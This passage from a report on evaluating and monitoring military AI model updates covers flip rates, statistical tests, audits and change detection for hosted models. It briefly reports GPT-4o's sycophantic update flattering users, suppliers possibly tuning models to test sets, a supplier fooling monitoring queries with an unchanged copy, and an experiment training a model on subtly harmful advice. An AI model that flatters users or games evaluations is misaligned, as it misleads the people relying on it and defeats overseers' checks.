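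| New version | 92% | 77% |

If the testers had run only the new version on the new items, they would have seen it score 77%, compared with 92% on the core, and might have blamed the update. Because the old version scored 76% on the new items, they can see that these items are harder for both versions. The new version leads by one point on the new items, compared with four on the core. This may be chance, since one point is only two items out of 200. But if the lead keeps shrinking on new items, the testers should suspect that the core has leaked or that the supplier has tuned its model to it.

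Testers should draw most new items at random from recent use and keep errors reported by operators in a separate slice. The old version got every one of those reported items wrong, so the new version can't do worse on them. People then have to work out the right answer for each new item, which is probably the most expensive part of the job. They will make mistakes, and testers should rescore both versions whenever they correct a wrong answer.

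After each comparison, testers can add the new items to the larger independent set, which the manual requires to grow. But last year's score on 800 items isn't comparable with this year's score on 1,000, so testers should always report the score on the core separately. When the core becomes too old, they can run the current version of the system on both the old core and its replacement to see how much of any change in the score comes from the new questions.

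### Whether commercial benchmarks are good enough

Suppliers already publish scores on dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. In *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that these scores don't measure military planning. Popular benchmarks consist of fixed questions with clean data and clear answers, while a planning staff works with incomplete information against an opponent who tries to deceive it, and may have several defensible options. Jensen and Atalan add that programming benchmarks are useful to companies partly because each solved problem has a price, whereas a military plan has to balance the mission against the risk to the force.

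They therefore want to test models as a military would judge junior staff officers, on whether they understand the commander's intent and cope with ambiguity. They also call for uplift studies, in which people do the same task with and without AI, and for a shared collection of military benchmarks. They found that the number of papers on benchmarks for language models grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2% of benchmarks concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks and biosecurity.

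The 2% figure is weaker evidence than the rest of the argument. It comes from a simple search of a public collection of papers, which wouldn't include classified tests, and 2% of 8,000 papers would still be about 160. Jensen and Atalan are also proposing their own benchmarking project, but others have reached similar conclusions. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that fixed benchmarks reveal little about real-world performance in both government and business. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* calls for the Pentagon to run its own tests, including after it has bought a system.

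Commercial benchmarks are still useful. They cost the military almost nothing, results often appear on the day a model comes out, and the same test can cover every supplier. Many military jobs also depend on ordinary abilities. A model that has become worse at reading long documents will probably be worse at summarising long intelligence reports. Much of the work on GenAI.mil is presumably office work, which is closer to what civilian tests measure. So a bad benchmark result is a good reason to investigate or reject an update early.

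A good result on a commercial benchmark is much weaker evidence. Gains on well-known tests may not carry over to other tasks, as the relevance-grading results suggest, and suppliers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. I would use commercial benchmarks to choose which versions to put through a military test, but never to replace that test.

Planning is hard to score, but testers can score parts of it. For example, they could give a model a staff exercise in which one bridge can't carry tanks, and check whether its plan sends tanks across it. Experienced planners could then rate the rest of the plan without knowing which version of the model produced it.

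### The Pentagon's existing tools

The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, already offers guidance to help teams decide what to test. Its *Testing and Evaluation* lists four frameworks, which cover the model, its integration with other systems, the people who use it, and realistic operations. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, the framework on people, for instance, advises assessing training on representative troops instead of engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. But Jensen and Atalan point out that the office's guidelines don't include a collection of military test items.

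The office also runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme that develops testing software. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists tools that could help with several of the steps above. One library measures how similar two datasets are and detects data drift, so testers could use it to check whether recent drone footage still resembles the test set. The Natural Robustness Toolkit alters images to imitate realistic changes in sensors and conditions, which could help add images to a slice that has few. Another tool highlights the parts of an image that influenced a model's answer, which might reveal that a detector has learned to rely on the barn instead of the launcher.

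Kitware has made the last two tools, which it developed, open source, so allied militaries can use them too. Testers still need some real night images alongside synthetic ones, because a filter that darkens a daytime picture won't reproduce everything that changes at night. JATIC will be less help to a team testing a translation or summarising tool, because it also began with images. Its 2022 call to industry asked for software for object detection and image classification, according to Bennet (2022), in *DoD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation*.

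### The request for an evaluation harness

In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for an evaluation harness in a request named MYSTIC DEPOT. An evaluation harness is software that gives different models the same test items, records and scores their outputs, and reports the results. The two agencies also want methods for building government benchmarks, including for secret and top-secret work. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), the harness must work on networks with no outside connection, simulate poor communications and attack models automatically to find weaknesses.

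DIU wants to test new models against mission-specific benchmarks as suppliers release them, which would make it much easier to field a model within 30 days without skipping the tests. The benchmarks must resist gaming and use open models to set baselines, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. Open baselines are useful because the government can keep a copy of an open model and run it again years later. If the unchanged copy gets a different score, something in the test has changed.

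The harness must also give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors", according to the notice quoted in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026). This is difficult because a model's score can depend heavily on its instructions, as GPT-5 Mini's did. If every model gets the same instructions, the test may favour the model they suit best, but if each supplier writes its own, the test partly measures how well the supplier writes instructions. It would be sensible to test both ways and report both results.

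Companies had until 24 March to respond, and no award seems to have been publicly announced since. In January, before the DIU request, the software company Striveworks announced that the Army had selected it for a separate project to test and compare AI models. The announcement contains no test results.

DIU also wants to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two working together. Testing only the model can make an update look like an improvement when it makes the team worse. Suppose a model finds 80% of the warnings in a set of reports, and analysts using it find 88%. A new version finds 85% by itself, but it writes so confidently that analysts check its work less, and together they find only 86%.

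Team tests are slow, however. Analysts who have already read a report will remember some of it, so each trial needs new people or new reports. According to the guidebook, measures of how well people and machines work together are also still in development. A unit can't run a full team trial for every new model, but it should run at least one on the current version so that it has a baseline when a large update arrives.

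## Comparing an old version with a new one

Suppose an intelligence section uses a tool that marks each incoming report as urgent or routine. When the supplier releases a new version, testers run both versions on the same 1,000 reports, for which experienced analysts have already agreed the right answers. The tool and these results are invented:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
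|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 780 | 70 | 850 |
| Old version wrong | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 85% with the old version to 88% with the new one. The new version correctly handles 100 cases that the old one got wrong (positive flips), but fails on 70 that the old one got right (negative flips). The net gain of 30 cases accounts for the three-point rise in accuracy.

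### The negative flip rate and the compatibility score

The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of items the old version got right. Here it is 70/850, or 8.2%. The compatibility score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version keeps, which is 780/850, or 91.8%. The two always add up to 100%. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a paper on updating language models, calls this score backward trust compatibility. The name fits because people who have learned when to trust the old version will go on trusting the new one in the same situations.

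Many researchers divide negative flips by all the items instead, which gives 7.0% here. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on flips in image classifiers, uses that definition, and so do Echterhoff and colleagues. The less accurate the old version is, the more this choice matters. When Echterhoff and colleagues updated a small model, Phi 1, to Phi 1.5, negative flips on school maths were only 2.01% of all questions. But Phi 1 had solved only 3.41% of the questions, and Phi 1.5 got about 59% of those wrong.

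### Whether the gain is real

The new version might have done better by luck on these particular reports. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks this using only the 170 reports that flipped. If the two versions were equally accurate, each flip would be as likely to be negative as positive, like a coin toss, and testers would expect about 85 of each. They square the difference between the two counts and divide by the total:

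(100 − 70)² / (100 + 70) = 900 / 170 ≈ 5.3

If the versions were equally accurate, a result above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a result of 5.3 or more about 2% of the time, so the gain is probably real. A more cautious form of the test, which subtracts one from the difference before squaring it, gives 4.9 and leads to the same conclusion.

Giving both versions the same reports makes the test much more sensitive, because neither version can benefit from an easier set. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons between language models. In the median case, a test on shared questions needed less than half as many questions as the standard formula for separate sets requires.

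The 5% threshold for statistical significance is only a convention. Kotawala found two models whose scores differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The probability of such a gap arising by chance was 4.9% under one form of McNemar's test and 5.4% under another. That difference is too small to decide whether an update is accepted.

McNemar's test also can't show how disruptive an update is, so testers need the negative flip rate as well. If an update caused 500 negative flips and 500 positive ones, the test statistic would be zero even though all 1,000 reports had changed.

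### The translated reports

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 reports are machine translations. Testers chose these in advance as an important slice, and now look at them separately.

| | Reports | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated | 100 | 80% | 68% | 16 | 4 |
| All others | 900 | 85.6% | 90.2% | 54 | 96 |
| Total | 1,000 | 85% | 88% | 70 | 100 |

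The new version gets 12 fewer translated reports right, and its negative flip rate on them is 16/80, or 20%. The overall score still rises because the new version gets 42 more of the other 900 reports right.

The formula for McNemar's test is unreliable with so few flips. A common rule is to calculate the probability exactly when there are fewer than 25, and *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows it when comparing methods of detecting AI-written text. Twenty coin tosses would split 16 to 4, or more unevenly, about 1.2% of the time, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

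Whether a unit should install this update depends on how many of its reports are translations. If more than 28% are, the new version will be less accurate overall than the old one. A headquarters that reads few translations might sensibly install the update, while a unit that mostly reads intercepted foreign messages keeps the old version.

Published results show similar losses. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested two updates of small models on 2,000 questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher overall than Llama 3 but got worse at physics, and Qwen3 scored 2.8 points higher overall than Qwen2.5 but got worse at law.

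### Flips that happen without an update

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so some flips are not caused by the update. Suppose the old version marks a borderline report correctly nine times out of ten. If testers run it twice, there is a 9% chance that it will be right the first time and wrong the second. Across a hundred such reports, testers would see about nine negative flips and nine positive ones even without an update.

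Testers can measure this by running the old version twice and comparing the results. Kaplan (2026) calls this a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. If the old sorting tool produces 25 negative flips against itself, the update probably accounts for about 45 of the 70. This is a rough estimate, since the new version may be more or less consistent than the old one. Kaplan notes that Chen and colleagues ran a similar check in their study of ChatGPT and found that a model gave different answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

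Running both versions several times on every item is better still. Cacioli asked each model every question ten times and compared the results with single runs. For the Llama update, the single runs flagged 329 questions as having changed, but 83 of these (25%) showed no reliable change over repeated runs. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions (42%) that had reliably changed. For example, if a model goes from answering a question correctly nine times in ten to six times in ten, it will often be right in both single runs. Some of the disagreement may instead have arisen because Cacioli's single runs always used the model's most likely answer, while the repeated runs allowed some randomness.

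Cacioli estimates that three runs per question are enough for a reliability of 0.90, where 1 would mean no random variation. This is probably too optimistic for borderline questions, because the estimate also includes many questions that the models always got right or always got wrong.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against turning down a model's randomness to get steadier test results. If operators use the tool with its normal settings, a test with other settings measures a different version of it.

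Repeated runs can't make up for having too few test items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise from a model's varying answers and noise from the choice of questions. Running the same 1,000 reports ten times measures more precisely how each version handles those reports, but next month's reports may be harder. Repetition can still make smaller differences detectable. On a programming test with 164 problems, Wang calculates that two typical models would need to differ by about 11 points for the result to be significant if testers ran each model once and compared only their overall scores. Pairing the models' results on each problem reduces this to about 8 points, and adding repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

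### How many items a test needs

Before running a comparison, testers should work out how small a change it could detect. The answer depends on the share of items that flip in either direction, because more flips mean more noise. Kotawala gives a formula that, with the usual conventions, comes to:

items needed = 7.85 × (share that flips − change²) / change²

The number 7.85 reflects a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). To detect a 5-point change when a fifth of the items flip, testers need 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0025) / 0.0025, or about 620 items. Other versions of the formula give slightly more, so 625 is a reasonable working figure.

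| Change to detect | Share of items that flip | Items needed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20% | 150 |
| 5 points | 20% | 620 |
| 5 points | 10% | 310 |
| 2 points | 20% | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 20% | 15,700 |

This matters most for slices. With 100 translated reports, a fifth of which flip, testers can reliably detect only changes of about 12 points or more. The loss in the example was just that large, and they would probably have missed a loss of six points.

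Standard software can also mislead people about how many test items they need. Kotawala gives the example of comparing two models that score 65% and 60%, which requires 1,028 items. Three of the five formulas and calculators that Kotawala tried lead to 515 if the user makes a natural-looking adjustment for pairing.

These formulas assume that the items are unrelated, but military reports often aren't. Suppose the 100 translations come from ten radio stations, with ten reports from each. If the new version mistranslates one station's slang, it may get several of that station's reports wrong. Even a correlation of 0.1 within each station would make the 100 reports only as informative as about 53 unrelated ones. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, 432 questions seemed to be enough, but the number needed rose to 13,621 after allowing for questions on the same subject.

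A small test can also make an update look safer than it is. Suppose a different slice of 100 reports has ten negative flips and eight positive ones. McNemar's test finds no significant difference, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about nine points to a gain of about five. Kaplan's earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), sets in advance the smallest difference that matters, and treats two systems as equivalent only if every plausible difference is smaller than that. Testers who can tolerate a loss of three points should therefore check whether the results rule out a larger one, which these results do not. Detecting very rare failures takes far more items still.

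### False alarms from testing many slices

If an update changes nothing and testers check 20 independent slices of the test data at a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance is lower if the slices overlap, as night and snow images might.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 slices would need a result below 0.25%. Holm's correction is less strict. It multiplies the smallest probability by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) shows how much this can matter. On 546 patient descriptions, Gemini alone was right on 17 and Grok alone on six. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time if the models were equally accurate, but Holm's correction for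 four comparisons raised the figure to 10.4%. *evalci* (2026), a standalone library for comparing language models, automatically applies such corrections across every comparison it runs, including those a user might prefer not to report.

The loss on translated reports has a p-value of 1.2%, so it would not be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for 20 slices. Testers could still take the result seriously if they had named translations in advance as their main concern. But if they had picked the worst of 20 slices, the chance of finding a result that extreme by luck would be up to one in five. The best way to settle the question is to run both versions on newly collected translated reports.

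Corrections also make real losses in performance harder to detect. Missing a loss may be far worse than a false alarm, which leads only to another test. It seems reasonable to claim that an update is better only if the improvement is still statistically significant after correction, but to investigate any serious loss even if it is not.

### Weighting errors by consequence

So far, every flip has counted the same. But if the tool marks an urgent report as routine, a warning about an ambush may sit unread. If it marks a routine report as urgent, an analyst loses a few minutes. Suppose the flips in the example divide like this:

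| | Urgent reports | Routine reports |
|---|---|---|
| Negative flips | 12 | 58 |
| Positive flips | 4 | 96 |

The new version misses eight more urgent reports than the old one but raises 38 fewer false alarms. If missing an urgent report is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the new errors (12 missed reports and 58 false alarms) add 12 × 20 + 58 = 298 points of harm, while the corrected ones (4 missed reports and 96 false alarms) remove only 4 × 20 + 96 = 176. By this measure the update does more harm than good, even though accuracy rises.

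People will disagree about whether 20 is the right number, but they may not need to settle it, because the two versions score the same when the number is 38/8, or 4.75. Anyone who thinks a missed urgent report is at least five times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the old version, and that presumably includes most commanders. But these counts are small. Sixteen coin tosses would split 12 to 4 or more unevenly about 8% of the time, so testers should run both versions on more urgent reports before rejecting the update.

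One drawback of weights is that enough saved minutes can outweigh a missed ambush warning. A commander might therefore also set a limit, such as no increase in missed urgent reports, even if the weighted total improves. As with pass marks, it makes sense to set both the weights and the limit before anyone sees the results.

When a tool assigns more than two grades, testers should also check how it orders the reports. In one of the collections that Yu and colleagues used, updating Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 with the EXAM instructions raised the share of exactly correct grades from 54.1% to 59.8% but lowered the correlation between the model's grades and human grades from 0.435 to 0.210. An analyst who reads the highest-graded reports first could be worse off after that update.

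Even a change from one wrong answer to another can matter. Echterhoff and colleagues point out that users may have learned to cope with a model's usual mistakes. For example, if analysts know that a tool always grades weather reports too high, they can ignore those grades. That habit will stop helping them if the new version starts grading the same reports too low.

### Grading free text

A summary can be partly right, so testers have to decide what counts as a flip between right and wrong. The clearest method is to ask yes-or-no questions about each summary, such as whether it keeps the warning about the source and whether the map coordinates are correct. Somebody has to write these questions, but comparing the answers for the two versions shows what the new version no longer gets right.

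Echterhoff and colleagues scored summaries automatically with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and counted any fall in the score as a negative flip. When they updated Llama 1 to Llama 2, the average score barely changed, from 32.06 to 32.28, but 49% of the summaries scored lower. Many of those falls probably came from harmless changes of wording. The score can also miss serious errors, since dropping "not" from "not armed" changes only one word. Testers who use such scores should at least ignore falls no larger than those they see when they run the old version twice.

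AI graders are more flexible. Testers give another language model the report, the summary and a list of criteria, and ask it for a verdict. But if the grader randomly gives the wrong verdict on 5% of answers, the comparison will falsely show about 48 negative flips per 1,000 reports, even when both versions are always right. The models under test may add more noise than the grader. In Kaplan's experiments, they varied more than the graders did.

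Bias is harder to deal with. Kaplan argues that a grader's biases cancel out in a comparison as long as they stay the same, unless the change falls entirely within the grader's blind spots. For instance, a grader that is too strict about spelling will be too strict with both versions. But the argument fails if the update changes something the grader is biased about. If the grader favors long summaries and the new version writes longer ones, the score will rise even if the summaries are no better. People should therefore check a sample of the grader's verdicts, including some on which the versions appear to agree, without knowing which version wrote which summary.

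Suppliers may also update the AI models used as graders. The results from Yu and colleagues are directly relevant to this risk, because their models were acting as graders. Testers should use the same version of the grader throughout a comparison. If they have to replace it, they can regrade the saved outputs from both versions of the system with the new grader.

### Whether to rewrite the instructions for each version

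A new model may need different instructions from the old one. Testers can keep the old instructions fixed or rewrite them, and the two methods measure different things. Suppose the sorting team tries all four combinations, again with invented figures:

| | Old instructions | Instructions rewritten for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 85% | 83% |
| New model | 88% | 92% |

Testing the new model with the old instructions shows what will happen if the unit replaces the model and changes nothing else, which is a gain of three points. Changing both the model and the instructions gives a gain of seven points, but some of it may come from the effort that went into the new instructions. With equal effort on its instructions, the old model might have reached 87%. To compare what the models are capable of, testers need to put the same effort into each model's instructions. They also need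 to develop those instructions on separate reports, because otherwise they will fit them to the test.

Yu and colleagues kept the instructions fixed and reused the EXAM questions that the earliest model in each family had written, so that any change came from the model doing the grading. With EXAM, average accuracy was 51.6% for Qwen2.5, 17.2% for Qwen3 and 62.7% for Qwen3.5. A team using those instructions would have been right not to install Qwen3 as it was, but could not have learned from this method whether different instructions could fix the problem, a question Yu and colleagues leave to future research.

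Whether to test with fixed or rewritten instructions depends mainly on whether anybody will rewrite them. Few of the people who built custom agents on GenAI.mil will do so on the day a new model arrives, so a test with fixed instructions better predicts what they will experience. A large programme with its own engineers should probably test both ways, starting with fixed instructions because that takes less work. Rewritten instructions can also cause negative flips, so the team must compare the new model and its final instructions with the old version again.

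The same reasoning applies to other components. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures the negative flips caused by replacing a system's document search component. If an update replaces both the search component and the model, testers can run all four combinations of old and new versions to see which change caused a loss.

Testers should also compare versions in every mode that operators use. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then checked whether it behaved worse on other subjects. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers showed no detectable effect until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behavior got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan used small models and caused the change deliberately, so an ordinary update may not have the same effect. But it would still be risky to test Grok only in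 expert mode if most officers use it in fast mode.

### Training new versions to keep old answers

Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during training. They can combine several models' answers, which reduces the effect of any single model's quirks but takes more computing power. They can also train the new model partly to imitate the old one. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) uses a simpler method and blends the weights of the old and new models. If a weight is 0.40 in the old model and 0.60 in the new one, an equal blend sets it to 0.50.

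Echterhoff and colleagues developed a method for language models adapted to a particular task. The method adds a small set of extra weights to the new model and trains them on the task. When the model being trained predicts the next piece of text correctly, the training moves it closer to the ordinary new version, and otherwise closer to the old one.

| Update and test | Accuracy, ordinary update | Accuracy with the method | Negative flips, ordinary update (share of all items) | Negative flips with the method |
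|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, everyday situations | 72.9% | 79.5% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, everyday situations | 78.0% | 77.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, school maths | 48.2% | 50.7% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, school maths | 30.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

In the best case, the Llama update, the method cut negative flips by about 40%. But it also cut total errors by about 24%, so one would expect more than half of the improvement from greater accuracy alone. The method worked best when the old and new versions were about equally good. When the old model was very weak, as Phi 1 was at maths, imitating it lowered accuracy by three points and prevented almost no negative flips.

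*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with image classifiers that have to learn new categories, much as a military system might have to learn a new type of rocket launcher. The method is meant to preserve how clearly the old model separated its original categories. On two standard image datasets, it greatly reduced negative flips while keeping accuracy competitive with other methods. However, developers have to train an additional reference model and adjust the method for each dataset.

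All of these methods require access to the model's training, and most need the old model's weights. A military could use them on a detector that it retrains itself, or on an open language model, but not on Gemini or ChatGPT without the supplier's help. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that with these methods a new model may inherit the old one's biases. If the old version regularly underrated reports from one region, a new version trained to imitate it might do the same, and the error wouldn't show up as a negative flip because the old version made it too.

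## Monitoring a fielded system between updates

A system's performance can change without an announced update. Opponents may adopt new camouflage, or a supplier may quietly alter a model that runs on the supplier's computers. The military then has no new version to compare with the old one, so it has to detect the change while the system is in use.

### Signals from everyday use

The strongest evidence comes from checking outputs against what turned out to be true. If a detector reports a rocket launcher beside a barn and a patrol finds a hay trailer there, the detector was wrong. But it may take days or months to learn the truth, and these checks cover a biased selection of cases. Patrols mostly go where the detector reported something, so they rarely find the launchers it missed. Acting on a warning can also hide whether it was right. If a convoy changes its route because of an ambush warning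 and nothing happens, a correct warning will look like a false alarm.

Audits avoid some of this bias. Each week, somebody draws a random sample of recent outputs, and experienced analysts work out the right answers without seeing the system's. The sample will include reports that the system marked as routine and nobody would otherwise have reread. Results can arrive within about a week. However, auditors work from the same report or image as the system, so a good decoy may fool both. A sample of a few hundred will also miss most rare errors, including serious ones.

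Operators often correct errors on the day they occur. For example, an analyst might change a report's grade from routine to urgent. A useful record of corrections includes the original output, the correction, the reason and the system's version. It also needs the number of outputs that operators reviewed, since 30 corrections in 300 reports are much more worrying than 30 in 3,000. The number of corrections depends on the operators as well as the system. If it falls from 30 a week to 10, the tool may have improved, or a new shift may be accepting its grades without checking them. Operators make mistakes too, so somebody should review a sample of their corrections before adding them to test or training data.

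Changes in a system's inputs can reveal a problem before many errors accumulate. In the earlier sorting example, the new version was more accurate than the old one only while machine translations made up less than about 28% of the reports. If their share rises from 10% to 35%, the unit should consider going back to the old version, even though neither version has changed. But many changes in inputs are harmless, and some dangerous changes are not visible in the inputs. For example, if an opponent gives an ordinary word a new coded meaning, the messages will look the same as before.

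Changes in outputs or confidence are the weakest evidence of how well a system is performing. A unit can easily and immediately measure the share of reports that the tool marks as urgent. If that share falls from 15% to 9%, the tool may be missing warnings, or it may have been a quiet week. The model's confidence scores can also mislead, because they may be just as high for a new kind of vehicle that it misidentifies every time as for familiar ones.

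### A weekly audit with a control limit

Suppose the intelligence section installs the new version of its sorting tool, and the first audits find that it gets 12% of reports wrong in use, as it did in testing. Analysts then audit 200 randomly chosen reports every week. They should expect about 24 errors, with some variation by chance. The standard deviation, which measures the usual size of that variation, is:

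√(200 × 0.12 × 0.88) ≈ 4.6

A common control limit is three standard deviations above the expected number of errors. Here that limit is about 37.8, so the section investigates whenever it finds 38 or more.

| True error rate | Errors expected per week | Chance of an alert each week | Average wait for an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (no change) | 24 | 0.3% | about 7 years |
| 15% | 30 | 7% | about 14 weeks |
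| 18% | 36 | 38% | 2 to 3 weeks |
| 24% | 48 | 96% | about 1 week |

This limit detects a doubling of the error rate almost at once, but it is slow to detect a small rise. A cumulative sum chart, a method from 1954, detects small rises sooner. Each week the section subtracts 27 (halfway between 24 and 30) from the number of errors and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it becomes negative. If the section investigates when the total reaches 18, it will notice a rise to 15% after about seven weeks on average instead of 14.

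Only about 20 of the 200 reports would be translations, too few to reveal a drop in performance that affects only translations. The section could audit extra translations each week and keep a separate count for them.

### Scheduled test queries for hosted models

A unit that uses a hosted model can also send it a fixed set of test queries on a schedule and compare the answers with those saved in the baseline. Answers that differ by more than the normal run-to-run variation suggest that somebody has altered the system.

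To show whether performance has got worse, some queries should come from real tasks and have known answers, such as 50 old reports to sort. They should not come from the independent test set, because every query passes through the supplier's computers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench, a civilian project that tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A military could easily afford that for five models, but probably not for every custom agent on GenAI.mil.

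Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues developed a much cheaper query that detects only whether something has changed. Every hour, they sent each model the letter "x" and asked for a single token (a word or part of a word). They recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely replies. These probabilities vary a little between requests, but their averages shift after even small changes to the model or the computers running it.

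The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (each one provider's service for one model) for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or slightly less than one per endpoint per year. Almost all affected models with published weights, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. At 2025 prices, checking one model hourly would cost about 14 cents a year.

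Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through a large commercial gateway returned these probabilities, so they developed a method that needs only the text of the reply. They looked for short prompts for which a model was about equally likely to begin its reply with either of two words, because even a tiny change to the model tends to make one of them more likely. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different, larger model.

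Neither method can show what changed or whether the answers got worse. It would make sense for a unit to send the cheap queries constantly and the graded ones whenever the cheap ones detect a change. A supplier could also learn to recognise such unusual queries and answer them from an unchanged copy of the model, although its reputation could suffer if customers found out.

### Cases from commercial services

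On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in most of the company's tests, and the small group of users who first tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction over the testers' doubts. Within two days of the full release, it could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that this had been a mistake.

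OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on, and its early assessment was that this probably made the model more agreeable. A military planning tool could go wrong in the same way. If staff officers rate its answers, a version that praises their plans may get higher ratings than one that points out that a bridge can't carry tanks. Corrections are better evidence than ratings because they record what was wrong.

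Anthropic took much longer to find the faults that affected Claude later that year. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), from 5 August an error sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong type of server. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests made the first fault much worse, and at its peak two days later it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. All three faults were in the infrastructure around the models, so customers who checked only the model's name would have seen nothing unusual.

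Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its own evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced on 12 September that it had found the causes, more than five weeks after the first fault began. Scheduled test queries might not have found that fault quickly either. When it affected 0.8% of requests, a customer who sent one query an hour would have had only about an 18% chance of reaching a faulty server on any given day.

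In March and April 2026, three changes to the software around Claude made Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives this account:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an hour's idleness | 26 March | 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the tool became forgetful |
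| Instruction to write shorter replies | 16 April | 20 April | One evaluation later showed a 3% drop for two models |

Customers who connected their own software directly to Claude saw no change, so test queries sent only through that connection would not have revealed any of the three problems. A military unit should send its test queries through the same portal that its operators use, with the same instructions and default settings. Some queries should imitate long sessions with breaks, since a single question would never have triggered the deletion bug.

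Suppliers still have such problems. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI began investigating a possible problem with its 6.1 Sol model for customers who connect their own software to it, according to OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). Its first notice gave no cause, but even such a notice is useful to a unit whose test answers changed that morning, so someone should watch suppliers' status pages.

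### Difficulties in military use

A military may not learn for months, if ever, whether a detector was right about a vehicle in enemy territory, whereas civilian companies usually hear from unhappy users within days. The military should save each output with the time and the system version, so that it can match late evidence to the version that produced the output. The cases it can confirm early will often be easy ones, such as vehicles parked in the open, so early results may make the system look better than it is.

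Units without a network connection can't send their records back or receive alerts. A drone team could carry a small set of test images and run them before each mission. If the detector's outputs differ from its baseline, its software or hardware has probably changed. But fixed test images can't reveal new camouflage, so the team also has to record what it sees and send those records when it reconnects.

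Classification can keep developers from seeing the errors they need to fix. If a tool mistranslates a secret intercept, an analyst may not be allowed to show the message to the supplier's engineers. Testers with the right clearance could write an unclassified message that triggers the same error, or report only the number and type of errors. Both methods lose detail, and even a short description such as "misses launchers under nets at dusk" may be secret.

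The records are also sensitive because a list of the questions a headquarters has asked may reveal what it is planning, and a map of missed vehicles would show an opponent where to hide. But restricting access makes faults harder to diagnose. Anthropic found this in 2025, when its privacy controls kept engineers from examining many of the conversations in which Claude had gone wrong. Deleting records early is safer, but the military then can't check them against evidence that arrives later. One compromise is to keep full records for a limited time in a secure store and keep counts of errors for longer.

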